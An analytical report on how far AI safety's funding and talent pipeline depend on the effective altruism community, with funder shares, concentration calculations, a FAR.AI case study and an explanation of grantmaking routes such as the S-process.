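# Can AI safety sustain its own funding and talent pipeline without the effective altruism community?

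## AI safety, effective altruism and the meaning of independence

AI safety is research, policy work and organising aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI systems. Some of it is technical, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or finding ways to keep very capable systems under human control. The rest concerns laws, standards and the conduct of the companies that build the models. People in the field disagree about what it includes. The simplest definition covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find this in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work. Under that definition, auditing hiring software for racial bias would be AI safety. In practice, such work is usually called AI ethics, and *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic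 study of the field's habits and institutions, treats the people who do it as a parallel community.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and social network that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. It took shape between 2009 and 2011, and its first concern was poverty. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity, launched in November 2009. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, 17 people voted in 2011 to call a new umbrella charity the "Centre for Effective Altruism", and the last two words caught on, partly by accident, as the movement's name. EA has never focused on a single cause, and its members give to malaria charities, campaign against factory farming, and work on pandemics and AI. AI safety is one of the subjects that EA's methods and community lead people to work on, but people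 also work on it for other reasons.

The rationality community formed around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and then LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2009. Its members share an interest in reasoning well and correcting for bias, and it does not ask them to give anything away. Yudkowsky had worried about AI for years before he launched LessWrong, and many of his readers came to share the worry. The community has always overlapped so much with EA that *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats the two as parts of one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. That is a fair description of many people's social lives, but it is too broad for questions about money, since a LessWrong reader, a malaria donor and a machine learning engineer in a government office can all have opinions about AI risk without having a common source of income.

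### How they grew together, to 2021

Organised concern about AI is older than EA. The Berkeley-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The field had little money in its early years. According to *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety*, a post on the EA Forum, large donors were sparse between 2000 and 2010, and small donors covered a substantial part of the Singularity Institute's budget.

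EA brought AI safety a larger public and, before long, much larger donations. MIRI staff attended the first EA Summit in 2013. In the first survey of the movement, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty, and 54% supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" (short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-run prospects). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year. By 2019, 22% of those surveyed said they had switched from another cause to long-term or existential risks since joining. The *History* calls this change in sentiment slight, but funding changed substantially.

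Most of that funding came from what is now called Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker. It began in 2011 as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became an independent organisation in June 2017. Coefficient Giving says it began working on AI safety in 2015. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The 2017 grants were much larger, with Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* listing $30 million for OpenAI, then a young research company, and $3.75 million for MIRI. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund for smaller EA donors, also opened in 2017.

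Recruitment grew after funding did, and partly because of it. Early effective altruists often advised "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in finance or technology and donating much of the salary. From about 2015 the movement's central organisations played this down, because billionaire donors had joined and skilled people now seemed scarcer than money. AI safety fitted the new advice because it had a small funding gap and a great need for technical talent. 80,000 Hours, an EA charity that gives career advice, steered people towards the field, and university groups introduced students to the argument for it.

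*How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* (Acelas, 2025) describes the pipeline's development in stages. Before 2016, a few writers made the case for the field. From roughly 2016 to 2021, their most engaged supporters built up skills and connections through EA conferences and university groups, an introductory course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, and the research mentorship programme now known as MATS. When public interest rose in 2022, there was already a trained community. Acelas presents this as a simplified story and asks readers what it leaves out. He treats EA and AI safety as a single community, so we cannot learn from his account how much of the success would have happened without EA.

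An exchange on the EA Forum addresses that question more directly. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Barnes drew the two as overlapping circles and suggested that each should now grow into new areas of its own. A reply said that global health and animal welfare existed before EA and apart from it, whereas AI safety "grew up inside EA". That is about right for salaries and recruitment, but the ideas behind AI safety predate EA by most of a decade.

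### Four kinds of dependence

Whether AI safety depends on EA is really four questions, which can have different answers for the same organisation.

One meaning of independence is financial, and concerns whose money funds the field. This is the easiest kind to measure and the one people usually have in mind. Donors think about it too. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who made his money from Skype, told Effective Altruism Global (2018) that he could not easily give more to one of his favourite grantees, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, because his share of its income would become too large.

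Choosing grants is separate from funding them, because wealthy donors rarely review applications themselves. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Moskovitz and Tuna provided the money, and hired programme officers found and assessed the grants. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, invites other donors into its funds. If a donor with no interest in EA joins one, the field's funding becomes more diverse, but the same people still choose the grants.

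AI safety's dependence on effective altruism for staff lies in how people first hear of the field and find jobs in it. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists career guidance, student groups, shared offices, podcasts and workshops among the routes in. Some of these are fragile. According to the guide, a university group can greatly increase the number of students who enter the field but can easily fall apart without strong organisers.

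A field can also depend on a community for ideas, meaning the judgement about which problems deserve the work. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* calls effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now) foundational to the field, and traces how they circulate through web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related complaint that, by building their own intellectual ecosystem, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Dependence on ideas is the hardest kind to measure, and it differs from the other kinds because nobody can withdraw an idea when a grant ends.

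An invented organisation, the Calder Institute, shows how the answers can differ. It has 20 staff, spends $4 million a year and tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

| Kind of dependence | Facts about the Calder Institute | Does it depend on EA? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $3 million from a hedge-fund manager with no EA ties; $1 million from a government contract | No |
| Selection | The manager follows a donor adviser whose staff all came from EA organisations | Yes, for three-quarters of the budget |
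| Staffing | 14 of the 20 staff found the field through EA student groups or career advice | Mostly |
| Ideas | Most tests look for models that evade human control; the government contract covers cyberattacks | Partly, though the worry about control is older than EA |

Calder's accounts would show no money from effective altruists, but the institute would probably lose three-quarters of its income if the adviser lost interest. If Good Ventures supplied the $3 million instead, and the staff had all come through ordinary doctoral programmes, Calder would look like a pure EA project in a funding database even though none of its recruits had come through the community.

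### Who counts as EA-linked

Any estimate of dependence turns on which funders go in the EA column, and a reasonable person could draw the line in two places.

The narrow definition covers grantmakers that EA organisations started or that describe themselves as part of EA today, provided they still choose grants in EA's way, by comparing causes and asking where a dollar does the most good. It also covers the donors whose money these grantmakers were set up to give away. The broad definition adds any donor who has documented personal ties to the movement, such as a signed pledge or a public self-description, or who relies on advisers from it. Calder's hedge-fund manager meets only the broad definition.

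The same distinction applies to recruits. In the narrow sense, a recruit is EA-linked if an EA group, event or adviser brought them into the field. In the broad sense, a recruit is EA-linked if EA-linked money paid for some step they took. Because such money funds a good deal of training, the broad count could include people who have never knowingly met an effective altruist.

Tallinn is the hardest donor to classify. Fortune (2020) describes him as a prominent backer of the Future of Humanity Institute, a donor to MIRI and an early supporter of OpenAI. He meets the broad definition, since Effective Altruism Global introduced him as a longtime effective altruist and he told its audience to follow 80,000 Hours' advice. But he said he was persuaded by reading Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias about recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI able to improve its own design might quickly run out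 of control. He was already giving talks on the subject in 2010, before effective altruism had its name. Neither his fortune nor his convictions came from effective altruism, so he stays outside the narrow group. It is a close decision, because the EA Forum's *History* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives, among funders with an EA perspective. Tallinn would quite possibly have funded AI safety even if EA had never existed.

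The founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, differ in their ties to effective altruism (EA). All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, a commitment that KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion at the company's listing price. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and Ben Mann wrote a blog post in 2019 explaining why he identified as an effective altruist. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, a small example of how far these ties extend. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. She has compared her relation to EA to that of someone who shares some views with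 a political ideology without belonging to it.

That nearly matches the broad definition, and she and the other three fit it. The public evidence for the rest is thinner. Jared Kaplan remembers a car journey on which he and Dario Amodei discussed which charitable causes could do the most good, but plenty of people outside effective altruism talk that way too. None of the seven is in the narrow group. If they give through an EA-linked adviser, the EA community will select who receives their own money.

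The classification of Coefficient Giving matters most because it is the largest funder in the field. The announcement of its new name does not mention "effective altruism" (Coefficient Giving, 2025). If independence depended only on the label, the new name would have made AI safety far more independent without changing any grants. Coefficient's approach changed much less. The announcement keeps the old criteria for choosing causes (importance, neglectedness and tractability), and the organisation says it plans to expand its partnership with Good Ventures. Smith, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that its founders and many early employees were sympathetic to EA, and KSL lists the EA community among the causes it has supported. Coefficient therefore belongs in the narrow group. It raised more than $200 million from donors other than Good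 Ventures in 2025, but the multi-donor funds it names are for lead poisoning and economic growth, so this is little evidence about AI safety funding.

Individuals also drop the label. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post reproduced on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. A survey of identity would record this as falling dependence, even if every one of them kept the same job and funder.

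### The removal test

A more useful test of independence than labels or origins alone is which work would continue, and who would pay for it, if EA-linked money or recruits stopped within a year. Over ten years, other donors might step in and the field might never face a shortfall, but within one year organisations have to rely on their reserves and whatever other income they already have or can quickly find. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, grantees of its charitable foundation, which had become a big EA donor, had much less than a year's warning.

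Calder shows how the test works. It has no effective altruist funders on the narrow definition, so removing them would change nothing. On the broad definition, it would lose the hedge-fund manager's $3 million and keep $1 million, enough for about five of its 20 posts at the present average cost. Those five would work on cyberattacks, because that is the work the government pays for. The tests for loss of human control would stop unless a new funder wanted them, so the institute would survive but lose most of its purpose.

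Cutting off recruits harms Calder more slowly, because all 20 staff are still there at first. But if four leave each year and would normally be replaced from the same sources as before, about three of the four vacancies lose their usual supply of candidates, and Calder must recruit elsewhere or shrink.

Global health is an example of a field that would pass the test. A commenter on Barnes's post made a rough estimate, by their own account, that EA spent $400 million on global health and development in 2021. That is well under 1% of the nearly $70 billion the world spent on development assistance for health that year. If all effective altruists left, some good charities would be in serious trouble, but the field would carry on because governments and foundations already pay for almost all of it.

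## How much of the money comes from effective altruist donors

To apply the removal test to the whole field, we need to know how much each donor gives and which donors are EA-linked. In 2025, the narrow group of EA-linked funders supplied about 72% of traced philanthropic money, and the broad group about 95%. Those shares are expected to fall to about 56% and 77% in 2026. More than half of that fall depends on one estimate of what the OpenAI Foundation will give, so it is only tentative evidence that the field is outgrowing the community that first funded it.

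### Yearly totals since 2017

No official body counts donations to AI safety. The best source for the years through 2024 is McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, which adds up the grants listed in the main funders' databases. It counts research on the dangers of very advanced AI and leaves out work on fairness, privacy and jobs. For 2025 and 2026, the most complete count is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* from Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund projects in public. The figures below come from the bulletin's 1 November 2026 edition.

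| Year | Estimate | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | All AI safety spending, as the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated it |
| 2019 | $40 million | Spending by effective altruists only, as 80,000 Hours estimated it |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Spending on reducing AI risk, as the philosopher Toby Ord estimated it |
| 2023 | about $80 million | Three funders: Open Philanthropy ($46 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($30 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($4 million) |
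| 2024 | $111 million | Nine sources, including a government programme and two company-backed ones; $88 million without those three |
| 2025 | $566 million | Manifund's list of funders |
| 2026 | $1,852 million | The same list with additions; mostly expected giving |

These rows don't all measure the same thing, and part of the jump after 2024 comes from a change of method. Manifund includes two large sources that are missing from McAleese's figures for 2024, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic. It also counts all of two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI ($324 million in 2025) and one for global catastrophic risks ($85 million), whereas McAleese counted only AI safety grants. Most of the growth is still real. Coefficient has reported committing $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building alone, more than five times the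 $63.6 million that McAleese found for 2024.

The figures for earlier years also have problems. McAleese counts $19.9 million in 2024 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives, including $13.2 million for AI safety. A copy of the fund's homepage on Longterm Wiki shows $41 million for the same year, and neither source explains the gap. Annual totals also depend on timing, because funders often book several years' support at once. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave a Berkeley research centre $11 million that was meant to last five years.

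Counting the money foundations grant is better than counting the money they receive, as one donation shows. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million. That is more than everyone on Manifund's list combined gave in 2025, and McAleese leaves it out of the yearly totals. The institute granted about $7 million in 2025.

Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of McAleese's total for 2024, or 72% excluding the government and company programmes. Coefficient's share in 2025 was also 72%, but the match is partly coincidence. Longview reports that its AI safety giving more than doubled to over $60 million in 2025, so it must have moved under $30 million in 2024. Adding $30 million to McAleese's total would lower Open Philanthropy's share to 45%, or 54% excluding the government and company programmes.

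### Shares and concentration

Manifund's table gives the amounts below; the shares are calculated from them. A dash means that Manifund gives no figure.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | 2026 expected, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
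| Astralis Foundation | – | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
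| **Total** | **566** | | **1,852** | |

The largest share is a simple measure of concentration, but it ignores how the rest of the money is divided. Economists often use the sum of squared shares instead. If funder *i* supplies a share *sᵢ* of the total, then

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *sₙ*²

and 1/*H* is the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. Four funders giving a quarter each make *H* = 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so 1/*H* is 4. If one of the four gives nearly everything, 1/*H* falls towards 1.

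For 2025, Coefficient's share adds 0.722² = 0.522 to *H* and the other funders together add 0.019, so *H* is 0.54. Funding from the eight funders with a recorded amount is therefore as concentrated as if it came from 1.8 equal funders. In 2026, Coefficient adds 0.292, the OpenAI Foundation 0.018, Longview 0.012 and everyone else about 0.008. *H* falls to 0.33, which is equivalent to 3.0 equal funders.

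Coefficient's share is falling even though its giving more than doubles. It accounts for $591 million of the expected increase, nearly half. The other funders' combined giving goes from $157 million to $852 million, but some of that rise comes from missing 2025 data. Astralis, for example, has no figure listed for 2025, but it gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and part of that was presumably given in 2025.

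The calculation also treats every fund as a separate source, which is less accurate in 2026 than it was in 2025. Tallinn was the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, which recommended $34.3 million in grants, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In the main 2026 round, Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, is paying $29.0 million. Tallinn's contribution has hardly changed, so practically all of the fund's growth is Moskovitz's money.

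Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors fund projects together, and Tallinn offered $10 million. Grouping those sums by donor raises *H* for 2026 to about 0.35, or 2.9 equal funders. The correction is small only because Coefficient is already so large. The overlap matters considerably more to an organisation that sees the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a backup in case it loses Coefficient's support, because nearly half of the fund's money now comes from the same fortune that funds Coefficient.

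### Which donors are EA-linked

A commenter on the EA Forum post *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* objected that being "an EA funder" is not binary. That is true, and the way to deal with it is to classify each funder openly and check which classifications change the answer.

The narrow group includes Coefficient, the Long-Term Future Fund and that fund's successor. Forbes India's *Change agents* supports including Coefficient. It traces Cari Tuna and Moskovitz's early interest in AI to their embrace of effective altruism, although Tuna prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label". For 2026, the narrow group also includes Moskovitz's money in the other two funds and about $4 million that the Long-Term Future Fund and an offshoot are putting into Lightcone Commons.

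The broad group adds Tallinn, the donors who take Longview's advice, and Macroscopic, whose founders have long histories in the movement. It also includes the rest of Lightcone Commons, because donors there let evaluators drawn largely from the rationality and EA communities make the first judgement. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, is included because Coefficient supports it.

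Three funders are clearly outside effective altruism: the OpenAI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences (the research foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt) and the GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German technology investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026. Another three are hard to place, and the main classification leaves them out of both groups. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which a former BlackRock portfolio manager founded, also has many donors whose ties to effective altruism are unclear. Manifund passes on money from all kinds of people.

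| Classification | 2025 narrow | 2025 broad | 2026 narrow | 2026 broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main classification | 72% | 95% | 56% | 77% |
| Longview moved into the narrow group | 83% | 95% | 67% | 77% |
| Tallinn's money moved out of the broad group | 72% | 88% | 56% | 75% |
| The three unclear funders added to the broad group | 72% | 98% | 56% | 85% |
| OpenAI Foundation left out of the total | 72% | 95% | 65% | 89% |

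Whether to count Longview is the decision that most affects the narrow share. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview in 2018. It advises rich donors and mostly recommends grants for them to make with their own money. These donors may have no interest in EA beyond taking Longview's advice, which is a reason to leave it out of the narrow group. Someone who cares more about who picks the grants than about whose money funds them would include it, which would raise the share by about 11 percentage points in both years.

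Reclassifying Tallinn matters less. Before rounding, it changes the broad share by about six points in 2025 and by about two in 2026.

So far, the evidence that AI safety has found large donors outside the EA network is mostly about what the OpenAI Foundation intends to give. In 2025 Schmidt Sciences was the only funder on the list that was clearly outside EA, and it supplied 1.8% of the money. In 2026 three funders clearly outside EA are expected to supply 15%, but the OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of their $280 million. Without it, the share from clearly non-EA funders would be 1.9%, about the same as in 2025. The $250 million is Manifund's estimate, based on more than $130 million of grants that the foundation was finalising in June. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of those grants, and its programme covers biological defences and AI's effects on young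 people as well as the safety of AI models.

### How far to trust the figures

The 2025 shares are fairly reliable. Leaving out Coefficient's general catastrophic-risk fund lowers Coefficient's share only from 72% to 67%. The amount for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is a little too high. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the fund's 89 recommended organisations by subject and found that only about 86% of the money went to AI. Correcting for this would reduce the $566 million total by about $5 million.

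The 2026 figures are much less reliable, because most of them are plans. By 1 November, funders had reported making, recommending or raising roughly $670 million, a little over a third of the expected total. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page it has since taken down, and it now promises only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its interests, which include animal welfare.

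Past forecasts of AI safety funding have been both too high and too low. One reader of McAleese's overview projected that Open Philanthropy would give $80 million to AI safety in 2024 and the Future of Life Institute $30 million. McAleese's later figures were $63.6 million and about $5 million. Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money seems never to have arrived. By contrast, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14–28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons first expected a round of $15–25 million and now expects about $45 million.

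Coefficient's $1 billion affects the result more than any other figure, but it covers all catastrophic risks, including biological ones, and Coefficient has not published how much is meant for AI. If we assume that a quarter goes to other risks, Coefficient's share of AI safety funding would be 47% rather than 54%, the narrow EA-linked share would be 49%, and funding would be as concentrated as if it came from 3.7 equal funders. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether Coefficient will supply more than half of the money in 2026.

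The public grants database omits some of the largest grants, so it can't settle how much of the money comes from effective altruist donors. For 2026 it lists $287 million from Coefficient's two relevant funds. It leaves out $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to the research group Redwood Research, and $10 million to an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Those three grants total at least $240 million, nearly half of the Coefficient money that is publicly known. Because they all come from the largest funder, leaving them out makes the field's funding look less concentrated than it is.

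Manifund has tried to fill such gaps with Trace, a database of grants that combines funders' records with tax filings and recipients' announcements. *Announcing Trace* reported that the database covered $2.8 billion in August 2026, and by November it covered $3.5 billion. For funders that publish nothing, Trace uses rough estimates, which Manifund calls best guesses. For example, Trace puts the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's 2026 giving at $25 million, while Manifund's bulletin forecasts $40 million based on private communications. Trace itemises only 9% of the total it attributes to the fund over the years.

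Pooled funds create the opposite problem, because the same dollar can be counted twice. Coefficient supports BlueDot, which makes its own grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund is spending part of its last money through Lightcone Commons. Removing all of BlueDot's grants and the known amounts for the other two lowers the 2026 total by about $16 million, or less than 1%. Double counting matters more for small funds. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022, so McAleese subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund before adding the two funders' totals.

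The concentration figure also doesn't show whether the donors' wealth depends on the same industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI, as the OpenAI Foundation and the staff of AI companies obviously do. Splitting the funding equally among three funders would offer little protection if one fall in share prices could hurt all of them.

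Finally, the table leaves out most public and corporate spending, some of it very large. The shares above are therefore shares of philanthropy, which funds most independent nonprofits. They would be lower as shares of all AI safety spending.

### FAR.AI and the long donor list

An organisation can have many donors and still depend on one of them, because one funder's grants can be much larger than the others'. Among the five funders in Manifund's table with a published count of their 2025 grants, Coefficient made 232 of the 511 grants (45%) but supplied 89% of the money.

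FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety research organisation founded in 2022, is a useful test case because it presents its funding as diverse. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters for the commitments it received in 2025: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University) and the AI Safety Fund, which a group of AI companies set up. FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. It also argued that diversified funding would help it survive changes in the funding environment, which would be a strong argument if the five had given equal shares.

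The announcement doesn't give the amounts, and only one can be found in full. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000, about 3% of $30 million. That included an early grant of $200,000, which it had already paid, and a matching pledge of $719,000, which FAR.AI could collect only by raising money from other donors.

The size of two other funders' grant programs limits what they could have given FAR.AI. Schmidt Sciences awarded about $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025, an average of $370,000 each. The AI Safety Fund began with a little over $10 million in total and has spent most of it since 2024. A generous estimate is that FAR.AI received three average Schmidt grants and a tenth of the AI Safety Fund. Those grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole recommendation would add up to about $3 million, leaving $27 million for Coefficient and CSET.

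How Coefficient and CSET divided the money is not public, but Coefficient probably gave most of it, since it is likely a far larger grantmaker than CSET, a university research centre. If Coefficient gave $25 million and CSET $2 million, FAR.AI's funding from its five funders would be as concentrated as if it came from 1.4 equal funders, which is more concentrated than funding for the field as a whole. This split is an inference, and a large CSET grant would change the result.

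Tax filings can give a misleading picture of where the money comes from. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, a commercial summary of American filings, lists 14 grantmakers that gave FAR.AI $31.5 million between 2022 and 2025. Good Ventures accounts for only $1.4 million, about 4%, while National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation together account for 81%. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a charity and later recommends where it should go. The filings name that charity rather than the donor. According to Forbes India, Tuna and Moskovitz keep some of their money in such funds, so an unknown part of the 81% could be theirs.

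FAR.AI also makes grants to academics and independent researchers, funded by a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), according to the *Grantmaking* page on its website. A researcher who receives some of this money might list FAR.AI as a funder and appear in a survey as independent of Coefficient.

On these rough numbers, FAR.AI could lose the Survival and Flourishing Fund with little effect on its plans. Without Coefficient, it would have about $5 million of the $30 million, including $719,000 that it would receive only if other donors gave first.

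## Who decides where the money goes

Since most large donors leave the choice of grants to others, AI safety could gain many donors and still have few people deciding what to fund. The four routes below show the main ways of choosing grants. By Manifund's projections for 2026, about 94% of the money passing through these routes depends on Coefficient Giving's staff or Longview Philanthropy's advisers. The other 6% goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, which spread decisions among many more people.

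### Four routes from donor to recipient

Suppose that the Calder Institute, the invented testing organisation from earlier, wants $300,000 for a second team.

Calder has to convince Coefficient's programme staff. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused teams, and they usually find grantees through their own research. Even when they invite applications, they have already made some of the choices. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025), a guide for people proposing technical research, listed 21 areas, marking the staff's favourites with a star and those that would face a high bar with a dagger. It encouraged applicants with more than one idea to avoid the areas marked with daggers. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) goes further by listing initiatives the staff want to fund and seeking founders to start new AI safety organisations. Offers range from $200,000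 to more than $200 million. Calder's chances depend a good deal on whether someone at Coefficient already thinks its kind of testing matters.

Longview advises people who give at least $1 million a year, and its advisers design a giving strategy for each client before recommending any grants. It also runs private funds for donors who give more than $100,000. One of these, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Calder can't simply apply, because Longview finds most candidates itself and had no open call on 1 November 2026. Calder would need one of the ten people in Longview's AI programme to notice it.

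The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepts applications at any time. Calder would first ask for a Speculation Grant, a quick grant from one of about 40 Speculators, who each have a budget of $400,000–500,000. Receiving one is also the usual way into the fund's main rounds, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had done so. Without one, Calder would need an evaluator to add its application by hand. The application would then enter the S-process, through which the fund allocates most of its money.

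On Manifund, Calder would post a public proposal that anyone could fund. Some of the money comes from regrantors, people chosen to receive a budget and make grants on their own judgement, sometimes within days. Donors gave about $7 million to roughly 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, an average of $42,000, so $300,000 would be a large request. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has about one full-time employee, granted $2.77 million through its Manifund account in the same period. If the site's total includes that sum, as it presumably does, one small fund chose where nearly two-fifths of the money went, even though the site is open to any donor.

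### How the S-process divides a budget

The "S" stands for "Simulation", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The process lets a funder draw on several evaluators, whom the fund calls Recommenders, without making them agree. It has four main steps:

1. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant they assess, showing how much a further dollar is worth as the applicant's funding grows. The first dollars might keep a team employed, while later ones pay for less urgent work, so the curve usually slopes down.
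2. The funder reads the evaluators' notes, listens to their arguments and decides how much money should follow each evaluator's advice.
3. An algorithm gives the evaluators turns. At each turn, some of an evaluator's budget goes to the applicant whose next dollar that evaluator values most, after counting what the others have already given.
4. The funder settles the final amounts, and Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, arranges the grants.

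For example, a funder might give two evaluators, Ana and Ben, $300,000 each to spend in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much each of them values an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Evaluator | Calder | Legal project | Summer school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 8, 4 | 5, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Ben | 6, 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 5 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to Calder, and Ben gives $100,000 to the summer school. They do the same on their second turns. On her third turn, Ana values another $100,000 for Calder at 4 and the first $100,000 for the legal project at 5, so she funds the legal project. Ben gives his last $100,000 to the summer school. Calder ends up with $200,000, the legal project with $100,000 and the summer school with $300,000.

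The legal project gets a grant even though Ben thinks it is worthless. A committee that averaged the two sets of scores would have given $300,000 each to Calder and the summer school, and nothing to the legal project. Ben's choices also depend on Ana's. On his own, he would have given Calder $100,000, but she had already covered the part of its budget that he most wanted to fund.

If the funder came to trust Ana more and moved $100,000 from Ben to her, Calder would get $300,000 and the summer school $200,000, even though the funder had not assessed any applicants.

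Ana could try to cheat by hiding her enthusiasm for Calder so that Ben pays for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, accepts that people can game the system a little but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. He has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times.

Real grants show the same effect. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its evaluators into a Main Track, a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of power, and a Fairness Track concerned with people who have little power. In 2024 it recommended $505,000 for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The fund's results attribute $352,000 of that, or 70%, to the Freedom Track, $71,000 to the Main Track and nothing to the Fairness Track. The other $82,000 came from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", apparently an artificial evaluator that averages the human ones.

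### The 2026 round and its disputed grants

In its main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants to 114 organisations. When applications opened, the fund named Jaan Tallinn as the funder (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026), but Dustin Moskovitz has since joined him and is paying nearly half. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) describes an earlier round with both Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, so Manifund seems to be wrong in calling this the fund's first round with more than one funder. More importantly, Moskovitz, who mostly gives through Coefficient, let a different group of evaluators guide $29 million.

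About half of the round's money followed the advice of one small panel, the Freedom Track. The fund had expected to recommend $2–4 million through that track, but the final figure was $31.22 million. The Main Track accounted for $13.49 million, the Fairness Track for $8.02 million and the averaging recommender for $10.40 million. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, counts six evaluators on the Main Track, including himself, and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. Even with twelve evaluators, three can direct much of the money if the funders strongly prefer their advice. The totals don't show why the funders preferred the Freedom Track.

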